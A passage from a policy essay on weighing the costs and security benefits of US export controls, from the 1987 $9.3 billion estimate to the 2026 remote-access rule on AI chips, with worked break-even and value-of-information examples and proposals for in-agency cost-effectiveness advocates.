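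Enforcing a control also takes investigators' time away from other shipments, which is easy to overlook. An American customs officer abroad told the 1987 panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs."

### The 1987 estimate of $9.3 billion

The panel commissioned an estimate of what the controls cost the American economy. The consultant Finan's *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* put the cost at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs for 1985.

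Finan compared the controls with a situation in which every member of CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their Cold War controls, ran the same system. His figure is therefore mostly the cost of being stricter and slower than America's allies, rather than the cost of controls compared with free trade.

| Component | Billions of dollars, 1985 |
|---|---|
| Lost sales to Western countries | 5.9 |
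| Lost sales to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 |
| Companies' administrative costs | 0.5 |
| Reduced research spending | 0.5 |
| Value of licences refused | 0.5 |
| Lost profits | 0.5 |
| Total | 9.3 |

The largest component came from an accidental experiment. In April 1984 the Commerce Department stopped requiring individual licenses for about half the categories of analytic instruments (machines for laboratory measurement). Eight months later it reimposed controls on many of them. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial output, the panel's analysts found that exports rose about 7% above the level they would otherwise have reached, then fell 12% below it.

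Finan assumed that American exporters lost 10% of their sales in allied countries to individual licensing, and he applied that rate to every kind of licensed product. He adjusted the rate for other Western destinations, using interviews and his own judgement. He halved it for exports under bulk licences and used a tenth of it for goods that companies could ship without applying for a licence.

Nearly two-thirds of the total therefore rests on one type of laboratory equipment. Finan saw no reason to think the case unusual, but he described the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate. He also thought it was too low, because he had left out small companies that never tried to export and customers who had gradually lost trust in American suppliers. But he counted some money twice, because he added lost revenue to lost research spending that some of that revenue would have funded.

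A bigger problem is that lost sales overstate the national loss. Elwell (2000), in *Export Controls: Analysis of Economic Costs*, written for the Congressional Research Service, explains that the engineers and factories behind a lost export make something else instead, usually of less value, and the country loses only the difference. From studies of other trade restrictions, Elwell estimated that difference at 5% to 35% of the lost sales. For Finan's $7.3 billion of lost exports, this would be about $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion.

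Elwell applied the same percentages to a study of the controls in 1995, which had put lost exports at $10 billion to $40 billion. This gave a national loss of $0.5 billion to $14 billion, most probably $2 billion to $4 billion. These figures exclude any lasting damage to innovation, which could be many times larger. Elwell considered that damage much less certain, since American income per person had grown at a steady 1.8% a year for 125 years under very different trade policies. However, average national growth could stay steady even if one industry that the armed forces depend on declined.

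The panel published Finan's number as a frame of reference and said its recommendations were not based on it. Newspapers left out this caveat. The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* reported the whole $9.3 billion as lost sales. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported that the controls had not significantly improved national security, although the panel had affirmed a "compelling justification" for them. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official whose office oversaw export controls, denounced the report and its authors.

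### The benefit side in the 1980s

The Pentagon had itself tried to measure the benefits in 1985. Military and technical experts chose 79 applications, most of them rejected, to export important technology directly to the Soviet bloc. They estimated that approving the applications would have saved the Soviet Union $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion over 13 years, and that the United States and its allies would have had to spend about the same amount to compensate.

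The National Academies panel doubted these figures. The Pentagon's experts had not checked whether the Soviet Union could get the technology elsewhere or use it. The panel asked for the supporting data and did not receive them.

Comparing about $1 billion a year in benefits with $9.3 billion in costs would be misleading, because the two estimates cover different trade. The Pentagon's estimate covered highly sensitive goods going directly to the adversary. Finan found that most of the cost came from goods of low or medium military importance going to friendly countries, where buyers could easily switch to other suppliers. He estimated that 94% of licensed trade fell below the most critical level. A government in that position could remove much of the cost with little loss of security by dropping the least important entries, but it would have to weigh its controls entry by entry to find them.

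### Share prices and the controls on China

Crosignani, Han and colleagues measured costs differently in *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024, revised 2025), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to its restricted lists and used a database of commercial relationships to identify those organisations' American suppliers. For 156 suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022, they compared each supplier's share price with the price predicted from general market movements.

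In the 20 days after a Chinese customer was listed, its supplier's shares fell by an average of 2.5% more than expected. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 together lost about $130 billion. The researchers also compared suppliers with similar exporters whose Chinese customers were not on the lists. Over the next three years, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. Their investment did not change significantly, but banks charged them more for loans.

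The suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as BIS intended. They also became more likely to drop unlisted Chinese customers, perhaps fearing that these customers would pass goods on or be listed next. They did not make up for the loss with new customers at home or in friendly countries. Meanwhile, the listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States increased their sales. If the replacement goods were good enough, the controls brought less security than one would expect from the lost trade.

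The $130 billion is a one-off fall in the value of companies, so it isn't directly comparable to an annual figure such as Finan's. At an assumed return of 7%, it corresponds to about $9 billion a year in lost profits. This is close to Finan's $9.3 billion only by coincidence, since Finan used 1985 dollars and counted mostly sales.

Share prices also reflect what investors expect, including any further controls or retaliation they fear, and investors can be wrong. The study covers listed companies and controls on named customers, so its findings may not apply to the chip thresholds. It contains no estimate of the security gained. Crosignani and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a control can benefit a country even if it reduces the value of its companies.

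In *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, three of the four researchers, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, later examined how the losses affected American savers. They found that mutual funds holding the affected shares had lower and more volatile returns.

### What is known about the chip controls

There is much less evidence on the cost of the chip controls themselves, and it comes mostly from the companies. In May 2025 Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for unsold stock, after the government began requiring licences for its H20 chip. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the following quarter. These are one company's figures for one product. The loss would be smaller if Nvidia could use the same factory capacity to make chips for other customers, which is easier when AI chips are scarce. The chip industry's 2026 letter to the Commerce Department mentioned billions of dollars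 in exports waiting for licences, but some of those sales may still go through.

JD Supra reports that President Trump agreed to allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25% fee for the government. The fee puts a rough price on access to one class of chip, but it does not measure the security given up. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales for one quarter of 2026, on which the fee would be $600 million. If Nvidia pays the fee out of its profits, the money only moves from American shareholders to the American government. The country gains from the fee itself only to the extent that Chinese buyers pay it through higher prices.

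BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said in the agency's announcement of the January 2026 rule that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He may be right, but a benefit described in those terms cannot be compared with the computing power China gains.

### Break-even analysis

Officials can use break-even analysis to weigh a control's security benefit against its cost without measuring the benefit directly. They calculate how large the benefit must be to equal the cost, then ask experts whether a benefit of that size is plausible. The Department of Homeland Security has used this method for rules against terrorism, where nobody can predict the number of attacks.

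Take an invented control that costs $2 billion a year and is meant to prevent an event that would cause $200 billion in losses. The control breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of that event by

$2 billion ÷ $200 billion = 0.01, or one percentage point.

Cutting the probability from 3% to 2% would be enough to cover the control's cost. If the probability started at only 0.5%, the control would cost more than it saved even if it removed the danger completely.

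The calculation gives engineers and intelligence analysts specific estimates to discuss instead of a vague argument about security. Suppose they agree that the event has a 2% chance of happening each year if the rival lacks the restricted chip and a 5% chance if the rival has it. A perfect control would cut the probability by three percentage points, so this one needs to be only a third as effective to justify its cost. If smuggling and foreign substitutes would let the rival get equivalent chips three times out of four, the control cuts the probability by 0.75 percentage points and is worth $1.5 billion, less than it costs. If they would do so only half the time, the control is worth $3 billion, more than it costs.

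Because the sum is yearly, it also works for a control that only delays a rival. The control is worth keeping until the rival can make its own chip.

### What better advice is worth

The same kind of arithmetic can put a value on expertise. Suppose another hypothetical control costs $2 billion. There is a 30% chance that the rival needs the item, in which case the control brings $6 billion in benefits, and a 70% chance that it brings only $0.5 billion. Imposing it would produce a net gain of $4 billion in the first case and a net loss of $1.5 billion in the second.

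An official who has no further information can expect a small gain from imposing it:

0.3 × $4 billion − 0.7 × $1.5 billion = $0.15 billion

Suppose a technical assessor identifies the correct case 80% of the time, in good and bad cases alike. If the official follows the advice, the government imposes the control in 80% of the good cases and 20% of the bad ones. The table multiplies each result by its probability.

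| Approach | From the good case ($ billion) | From the bad case ($ billion) | Expected net gain ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impose without advice | 1.20 | −1.05 | 0.15 |
| Follow an assessor who is right 80% of the time | 0.96 | −0.21 | 0.75 |
| Follow an assessor who is always right | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

The advice raises the expected net benefit from $0.15 billion to $0.75 billion, so it is worth $0.6 billion. Economists call this the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before deciding. The $0.6 billion is the $0.84 billion the advice saves by stopping bad controls, minus the $0.24 billion it loses by mistakenly blocking some good ones.

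Each extra percentage point of accuracy in a single decision adds $22.5 million, about twice the $10.4 million that IFP's formula gives as the yearly cost of a team of twenty technical specialists. Real controls may have much smaller stakes, but the comparison suggests that salaries are seldom a good reason to go without technical staff.

If the minister has already decided to impose the control, the advice has no value, because the expected gain stays at $0.15 billion whatever the assessor reports. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models may have been close to this case, since CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on it.

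Advice can also be useless to an official with an open mind. If the chance of the good case were 80%, the expected gain from imposing the control would be $2.9 billion. An assessor who is right 80% of the time could not change the decision to impose it, because the official would do better to go ahead even after hearing "no". The assessor would have to be right more than 91% of the time to change that decision. Scarce experts are therefore most useful on close decisions, where a plausible finding could change the choice.

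Waiting for advice also has risks, such as the stockpiling that BIS feared in 2022. In the example, waiting for the assessor is still the better choice if at least $3.5 billion of the $6 billion benefit survives the delay. If less would survive, the official should impose the control at once. An official who can easily reverse the control could also impose it now and have the assessor examine it immediately afterwards. This works less well if foreign customers who leave do not come back.

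### Objections to the arithmetic

The 30% in that example is invented, and in a real case someone would have to invent a figure too. Stating a guess as a precise figure can give it more authority than it deserves. The Pentagon's 1985 study was most widely quoted for the claim that Soviet acquisition of Western technology cost the West perhaps $20 billion to $50 billion a year, but the panel found nothing in the study's text to support it.

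An official who imposes a control without any figures is still betting that the benefit exceeds the cost. In the example, the expected benefit of imposing the control without advice exceeds the cost whenever the chance of the good case is above about 27%, so the official only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure. If informed people put it anywhere between 10% and 50%, the case is undecided, and finding out more is likely to be worth some money.

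Catastrophes are hard to weigh against cost for a different reason. If the feared event would cost $20 trillion, a $2 billion control has to lower its yearly probability by only one in ten thousand to justify its cost. No expert can say whether a control does that, so almost any restriction would pass a cost-benefit test. *Terrible Ifs*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that officials who plan for worst cases ignore how likely those cases are and take resources away from more probable dangers.

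When the risk is catastrophic, it is useful to compare different ways of reducing it. If spending $2 billion on protecting computer networks would reduce the danger more than the export control would, the size of the catastrophe is not a reason to choose the control instead. A government may also reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, as homeowners do when they insure against fire, but it should be able to state roughly how much more.

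Rivals also adapt to controls, unlike the floods and diseases for which governments often make these calculations. Crosignani and colleagues found Chinese companies adapting. Analysts can include this response, though they will often misjudge its speed. A control might cost $2 billion a year and bring $6 billion in benefits in its first year, with the benefit halving each year as the rival develops substitutes. It would then gain $4 billion in the first year and $1 billion in the second, but lose $0.5 billion in the third. Officials who expected this could write an expiry date into the rule.

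Some of what matters in these decisions cannot be priced. In *National Security Spending Doesn't Have to Clear Cost-Benefit Test, Obama Administration Confirms*, Goodwin argues that cost-benefit analysis is inadequate for decisions with many dimensions. He also argues that a government that exempts security from the test has no principled reason to impose it on health and environmental rules. His argument for consistency could equally support applying the test to all of them.

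A control on spyware may protect dissidents abroad, and few people would want a minister to decide whether to adopt it by putting a dollar value on the dissidents' safety. Analysts can list such effects beside the monetary total without converting them to dollars. If the measurable costs exceed the measurable benefits by $300 million, the minister can ask whether protecting those people is worth that much.

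The 1987 panel thought a strictly quantitative comparison was not feasible, partly because the benefits and costs of a control each involve both security and money. An effective control saves on defence spending, while lost sales can weaken the companies that develop military technology.

National Affairs' *The New Central Planners* raises a more political objection, that experts should design rules once the public demands them but should not decide when the government should intervene. Ministers can respect that division and still ask experts for the figures. For technology controls, though, a rule's design often determines whether it is worth having. The 2022 chip rule imposed costs on exporters from its first day, but its connection-speed condition removed much of the security benefit.

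### What American law exempts

Every American president since Jimmy Carter has required regulators to analyse the benefits and costs of proposed rules, according to *Improving Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2019). Most of the pressure that makes regulators do this analysis well does not apply to export controls.

In the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*, Congress gave most of BIS's export-control work a procedural exemption from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. BIS can therefore issue most rules without taking comments first. Companies also cannot use the Act to ask a court to overturn a rule as arbitrary, though they may still bring some other claims, such as constitutional ones.

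The threat of a lawsuit encourages agencies to produce a good cost-benefit analysis, even though the Act does not require one. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) credits the courts with strengthening the practice by requiring agencies to explain their reasoning. Congress required officials to consider a control's effect on the economy, but exporters have little way to enforce this because ordinary judicial review is unavailable.

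The duty to weigh costs and benefits comes mainly from presidential orders, which do not exempt dual-use controls as a class. Executive Order 12866 exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, but not rules on exports of non-defence goods. In a 2026 final rule, BIS acknowledged that the orders direct agencies to assess all costs and benefits and choose the approach with the greatest net benefit.

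In practice, the exemption depends on how officials classify a rule. The order requires a full analysis only for rules with large effects, generally $100 million a year or more, and it gives outsiders no right to sue. Officials classified BIS's 2026 rule as "not significant" under the order. They did the same for the November 2025 rule that suspended the restrictions on subsidiaries for a year, although those restrictions were important enough to feature in a trade truce with China. The classification also exempted both rules from a 2025 order requiring agencies to remove ten regulations for each new one.

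There are good arguments for giving BIS this freedom. Months of public comment would give buyers time to stockpile, and a court that suspended a control during a lawsuit could not recover goods exported in the meantime. A full account of the benefits might reveal what American intelligence knows about a Chinese laboratory. Presidents also use controls in negotiations, and a published estimate that a restriction's costs exceed its benefits would weaken their position.

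These arguments support acting quickly and keeping some evidence secret, but they do not justify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never publishing its reasoning about costs, most of which involves no intelligence. They also fit some rules less well than others. The January 2026 BIS rule made licences for H200-class chips easier to get. Buyers have no reason to stockpile before a restriction is loosened, so taking comments first would have done little harm beyond delaying some sales. Before the first chips were exported, competitors, AI developers and former officials could have challenged the claim that the sales would strengthen American technology.

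For an urgent restriction, BIS could issue the rule at once and publish a break-even calculation within three months, with any intelligence in a classified annex. The remote-access rule of November 2026 already allows 60 days for comments after it takes effect. Commenters could make better use of that time if BIS gave them its estimate of the rule's cost and of how much risk the rule must remove to justify that cost. The White House officials who decide whether a rule counts as significant could ask for this calculation without a change in the law.

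## Who argues for cost-effectiveness across agencies

Somebody has to ask for a break-even calculation, but few of the departments that handle technology controls gain anything by doing so. Congress will question Defense officials if a chip they allowed to be exported ends up in a Chinese weapons laboratory, but Defense loses nothing from its budget when an American company loses a contract to a German rival. Trade officials face the opposite pressure, because they hear complaints from exporters every week and almost never hear from the people a control has protected.

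Suppose a Defense reviewer can add a licence condition that would cost the exporter $2 million and prevent $500,000 of expected harm. The reviewer pays nothing to add it but runs a small risk of blame for leaving it out. A trade official might resist a condition that costs $500,000 and prevents $2 million of harm. Both officials could be honest and well informed, so better engineers in each department would not solve the problem.

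### Bodies that can speak for the whole

Several central bodies have a wider view, but none combines power over technology controls, technical staff and a duty to weigh costs.

| Body | Power | Staff | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), in the White House budget office | Can delay a significant draft rule or return it to the department | Roughly 50, mostly economists, lawyers and policy analysts | Does not review licences |
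| National Security Council | Can settle disputes in the President's name | Small, with many people on loan from departments | Has no duty to estimate costs |
| Council of Economic Advisers | Advises the President | A few dozen, many of them economists on leave from universities | Has no fixed place in export-control decisions |
| GAO | Can obtain documents and publish findings | More than 100 in its science and technology team | Usually arrives after the decision and cannot change it |
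| Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee | Publishes an opinion on a department's impact assessment | A small committee with a secretariat | Cannot stop a measure |
| The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board | Can send a draft impact assessment back | Full-time members from inside and outside the European Commission | Does not review licences, which member states decide |

The Council of Economic Advisers would be good at spotting errors like Finan's treatment of lost sales as a national loss, but nobody has to show it a draft control. The British and European bodies judge the quality of an assessment that a department has already written. After two negative opinions from the EU board, a proposal can go ahead only if the Commission takes a political decision to override them.

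OIRA has the most direct power over a costly rule. It circulates drafts to other departments, so officials with no role in BIS's own procedures can object. In February 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). OIRA's website listed the draft as under review on 26 February, and Commerce withdrew it 15 days later, according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

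The review stopped an expensive rule quickly, but the notice of withdrawal gave no reasons. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) quotes an industry source who called the draft "diffusion 2.0", after the Biden-era scheme that companies had opposed. The article also reports that President Trump saw chip exports as leverage in talks with other countries. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone compared the draft's costs with its benefits or whether it was withdrawn only because it interfered with those talks.

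### How departments settle a disputed licence

OIRA plays no part in individual licences. The departments handle those under a procedure that President Clinton set out in a 1995 executive order and that also appears in BIS's regulations.

| Stage | Who decides | Time for the decision | Time to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by departments | Defense, Energy and State make recommendations to BIS | 30 days | None needed; disagreement sends the case up |
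| Operating Committee | The chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | 14 days | 5 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11 days | 5 days |
| Export Administration Review Board | The Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, by majority vote | 11 days | 5 days |
| President | The President | No separate limit | None |

With the nine days BIS has for its first check, these periods add up to exactly 90 days, the overall limit for an application.

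In a hypothetical case, an American company wants to sell a precision measuring machine to a factory in Malaysia. Defense recommends denial because the factory also supplies Chinese aircraft makers, while the other departments would approve the sale with conditions. The case goes to the Operating Committee, where officials from the four departments discuss it and the chair approves the sale.

Defense now has five days to appeal. Only a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, can file the appeal, so an engineer who still objects has to persuade a political appointee to take up the case. If Defense appeals and loses three to one in the advisory committee, the Defense Secretary can take the case to the board and then to the President, but few licences justify that much of a cabinet member's time.

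The chair of the Operating Committee generally decides alone rather than by majority vote. Commerce can therefore overrule the other three departments at this stage unless one of them appeals, but they can outvote it at the next stage. No member at any level is responsible for estimating the cost of a refusal. Commerce comes closest, but the head of BIS describes the bureau as a national security agency.

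The procedure also works only when somebody makes a decision. The regulations give the under secretary who runs BIS a role in settling exporters' appeals, but no defined role in ordinary applications. TTNews reports that both the under secretary and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final word and delayed chip licences. Another department can appeal against an approval it dislikes, but it has little to appeal against while an application awaits a secretary's decision.

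### Licence conditions that BIS removed

Departments often resolve a dispute by approving a sale with conditions. Reviewers tend to add conditions when a technology is going to China or to a country that makes aerospace components for China. In its 2025 study, GAO found that BIS had sometimes removed these conditions without consulting the department that wanted them.

Defense officials identified seven licences from which BIS had removed at least one condition after the Operating Committee had agreed to it. They found out by chance, when they looked up old licences as precedents for new applications. BIS said that it had in the end imposed conditions on two of the seven. For the other five, it gave these reasons:

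- In three cases, the conditions repeated assurances that the exporter had already given.
- In two cases, the conditions concerned items or uses that were not part of the sale.

BIS relied on a memorandum with guidance on standard conditions that it had sent to the other departments in November 2014. Defense officials told GAO that the memorandum was outdated and confusing, that it was unclear whether the departments had ever agreed to it, and that the leaders of both agencies accepted that it did not let BIS act alone. BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to send such disagreements up for discussion instead. GAO doubted this would be enough, because the discussion had already taken place in the seven cases.

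BIS may have been right that the conditions were redundant. Removing a condition that only repeats an existing assurance reduces paperwork without reducing security, so it could be a small gain in cost-effectiveness. But Defense had agreed to those licences with the conditions attached, and it might have voted differently without them. It might also have known of a reason to keep a condition that looked redundant, for instance that breaking a licence condition can be easier to prosecute than breaking an assurance.

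Seven licences are very few for a bureau that processes tens of thousands a year, and Defense chose the examples. These cases could still affect other applications, because a reviewer who does not trust BIS to keep the conditions has a reason to recommend denial, which usually costs the exporter far more than conditions would.

GAO recommended that BIS consult the departments before changing their conditions and agree with them on written guidance. Commerce concurred in June 2025 but told GAO in December that it did not plan to respond further. GAO still lists the recommendations as open. It can repeat them or tell Congress, but it cannot make BIS carry them out.

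### What the remote-access rule does

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), renting out computing power did not count as an export under a January 2009 advisory opinion that BIS reaffirmed in 2014. The November 2026 rule places limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies but does not ban it.

Its main control requires a licence for chips going to data centres above the 12,000,000-unit threshold. The control counts computing power supplied to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, including their foreign subsidiaries. It still applies to the chips after export, so a data centre that later takes on such customers may need its own licence. BIS will review applications case by case.

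The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or posts to show to users, because it considers them less of a threat. The new licence requirement for Brazil and four South-East Asian countries exempts companies with American headquarters if the shipments are reported. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls.

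The rule also covers chip factories, which must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless the designer can show otherwise. It leaves designers in some countries fewer ways to do so. In a July letter, the Senate Banking Committee had complained that BIS opened a loophole here when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

An engineer can test the threshold by asking what a developer could train on the 760 or so H200s that it allows. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it used roughly 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train V3, a model it released in December 2024. The H200 calculates at about the same speed as the H800, so the training would take

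2,800,000 ÷ 760 = about 3,700 hours, or five months.

A Chinese company could therefore train a model like V3 in a single foreign data centre without crossing the threshold. Whether that matters depends on which harms worry officials. V3 is two years old, and leading developers now train on much larger clusters.

The threshold looks stricter when compared with the total amount of rented computing. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that China could have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s (range 680,000 to 1.46 million) by the end of 2026. An H100 has about the same score as an H200. Keeping a million H100s below the threshold would mean spreading them across around 1,300 data centres, and the rule counts centres together if their owners link them to share work.

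The exemption for recommender systems could be a larger gap. The same chips can recommend videos one month and train a language model the next, so an exporter needs evidence of what the customer is running, which a chip's data sheet doesn't provide.

### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule during a dispute over Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal surrounding Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier amid revelations about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

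On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the Treasury, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative had for months favoured putting Megaspeed on the Entity List. "But Commerce has the pen," he added (Mollman, 2026, *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*). Two days earlier, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) had cited sources who said President Trump approved action three times while Lutnick stalled.

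Bessent had an interest in blaming another department, and the other sources are anonymous, but his description still helps explain how the process works. A committee of departments adds companies to the Entity List by majority vote, and State, Defense and the Treasury can all sit on it. If all three supported listing Megaspeed, they should have had a majority or been close to one. It is unclear whether any of them forced a vote, and BIS would still have had to publish the listing.

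If BIS's statement is accurate, the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the remote-access rule. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* differs somewhat, citing two people familiar with the process who said shortly before the release that Commerce was completing the rule. An earlier report, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*, attributed the work to "a small group" within the administration. BIS's statement and the report about Commerce could both be true if one office drafted the policy and BIS turned it into regulatory language.

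The public record does not show which engineers chose 12,000,000 or what they tested it against. BIS names one of its technical directors as the contact for questions, but that does not establish that his division proposed the figure. The Treasury's investigators are used to tracing company ownership, which helps with a rule that depends on where a customer's parent company is headquartered, but AI model training is further from their usual work.

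There is a reasonable case for letting the centre write a rule when the responsible department will not act. Former Commerce officials allege such a failure in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). But the National Security Council normally settles disputes between departments. If the Council has helped write a rule, a department that thinks the threshold is wrong has to object to the people who chose it. That leaves OIRA, which also works for the President, as the main reviewer.

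### What the rule's authors disclosed about cost

Neither BIS's announcement nor the rule's summary estimates what the rule will cost companies or how much computing power it will deny China. EconoTimes notes that BIS did not quantify how much China had obtained through remote access. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) adds that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries and did not establish how much diversion better enforcement of the existing rules could have prevented.

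The exemptions show that the drafters considered some costs excessive. Exempting recommender systems protects a large commercial market, and exempting American companies keeps their foreign data centres supplied. But the exemptions don't show how large the remaining costs are.

Officials could have roughly estimated the business at stake without much difficulty. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, renting out a million H100-equivalents all year would bring in about $17.5 billion. The loss would be much smaller, because BIS will license some of the use, some is exempt, and data centres can rent chips to other customers. Officials could have published a range and asked companies to correct it.

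Companies and researchers can supply the missing figures during the comment period. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS will add up linked data centres. The firm also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 opinion to rent out chips may therefore face legal costs that estimates of future compliance costs would not include.

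### Congress's Office of Technology Assessment

For two decades Congress had its own office for questions like these, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created it in 1972, and it began work in 1974. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, chose its larger studies. Staff scientists and economists wrote these studies with help from outside panels, usually setting out options rather than recommending one.

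OTA studied export controls several times. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979) examined what the United States gained and lost by restricting sales to communist countries. A 1981 study of Soviet energy found that American companies were the sole or main suppliers of very little of the oil and gas equipment Moscow wanted, so an American embargo would achieve little unless allies joined it. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) considered how far controls could slow the spread of weapons of mass destruction and how to reduce the burden on exporters.

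OTA's work on missile defence made it more enemies. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, wrote a paper for OTA on President Reagan's plan to destroy Soviet missiles from space. He concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to base national policy on. The Pentagon's missile-defence organisation wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA had outside experts review it and stood by it. In a larger study in 1988, OTA warned that the system's software might fail catastrophically when first used against a real attack.

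Congress kept funding the programme after these studies, but the studies gave members who were not physicists an assessment from people who worked for neither the Pentagon nor its contractors. The executive branch could not tell OTA to stop publishing, so in that respect OTA was more like the cryptographers' panel of 2026 than like CAISI.

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut its own spending. They ended OTA's funding, about $22 million a year, and the office closed in September 1995. Critics said that its reports duplicated work Congress could get elsewhere and took too long, often more than a year. The complaint about speed was fair, since members often had to vote before a study was ready. Some conservatives also thought OTA leaned towards the Democrats, partly because of its missile-defence studies.

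Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million for this, but Congress left the money out of its final spending law. Part of OTA's work passed to the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, and to GAO, which began producing technology assessments in 2002 and expanded its science team in 2019. These bodies have much of the necessary expertise, but they lack a board of members from both parties who have committed to a question in advance and so have a reason to read the answer.

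### An advocate in each agency

Under one proposal, each department that writes or reviews technology controls would have a named cost-effectiveness advocate. The advocate would ask what a control is expected to prevent, what it will cost and whether a cheaper measure would work as well. She would see drafts, licence data and the relevant intelligence. The official in charge would have to answer her objections in writing.

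The US government already has parts of this arrangement. Executive Order 12866 requires each agency to name a regulatory policy officer, who is supposed to take part at every stage of rulemaking and look for the least burdensome approach. The National Taxpayer Advocate works inside the IRS, whose commissioner must formally respond to her recommendations within three months. A separate Pentagon office produces its own cost estimates for major weapons because the people running a programme tend to be optimistic about it.

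None of these examples shows that an advocate would improve export controls. The regulatory policy officers are a reason for doubt, since they have existed for decades without producing published cost estimates for BIS's chip rules. A right to a reply gives an advocate more influence than a title does, if the reply is due before the decision is final. GAO's experience with BIS shows that a recommendation achieves little when the recipient can stop answering.

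Delay is the easiest risk to limit. BIS handles more than a hundred licences a day, so an advocate who reviewed each one would bring licensing to a halt. She could instead review only new rules and licences above a certain value. For an urgent restriction, she might have five working days to object. The department could then proceed and reply to her objections within a month. This would cause little delay and leave a record of her doubts.

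Capture by industry is harder to prevent because companies hold most of the evidence about cost. Critics have accused the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which represents small companies in rulemaking, of passing on the arguments of large trade associations. An advocate who met only exporters could easily do the same. Publishing a record of her meetings would help. Krishna and Morgan's results on opposing experts suggest that requiring her to hear from someone who wants a tighter control would also help.

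She should also argue for tighter rules when they are warranted, because an official who argues only for looser ones is an advocate for exporters. In 2022, for example, she ought to have objected to the connection-speed condition because it gave up too much security.

Harms that are hard to quantify, such as a slightly higher risk of war, could still get too little attention. If the written reply must respond to a numerical estimate with another one, officials defending a control will be at a disadvantage. The minister should therefore be free to approve a control because of such a harm, as long as he names the harm in the reply.

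An advocate inside Defense would also depend on Defense for her next promotion, and might come to see costs as her colleagues do. A fixed term and a second reporting line to OIRA would give her some protection. She would also need the right to see rules her department did not write. An advocate at BIS with access only to BIS's drafts might not have seen the remote-access rule until it was nearly finished.

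Placing an advocate and two analysts in each of the four licensing departments would cost only about $4.2 million a year, at the $350,000 per person that IFP assumes for technical staff at CAISI. BIS could try the idea without a new law by appointing someone to review the comments on the remote-access rule and replying to that person in writing when it decides whether to keep the threshold at 12,000,000.

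## Checking afterwards whether the advice was right

Anyone who argues about the 12,000,000-unit threshold in the remote-access rule is partly guessing. Officials could find out in two years who guessed well, but only if somebody writes the guesses down now. An adviser who warned in 2026 that the rule "could increase smuggling" can claim to have been right after almost any outcome, and people who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it.

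### Recording predictions before a control starts

A checkable prediction needs a number, a date and a named source of evidence. The table shows what officials could have recorded for the remote-access rule, using invented probabilities and limits. The 1 million in the top row is the Institute for Progress's estimate of China's remote access at the end of 2026.

| Prediction | Probability | Evidence that settles it |
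|---|---|---|
| At the end of 2027, Chinese companies rent less than 500,000 H100-equivalents abroad | 45% | A new estimate by the same method as the 1 million |
| By then, a Chinese maker sells a chip that matches the H200 on three named training jobs | 30% | Tests at a national laboratory |
| Smugglers bring more than 200,000 H100-equivalents into China during 2027 | 50% | An independent estimate that officials choose in advance |
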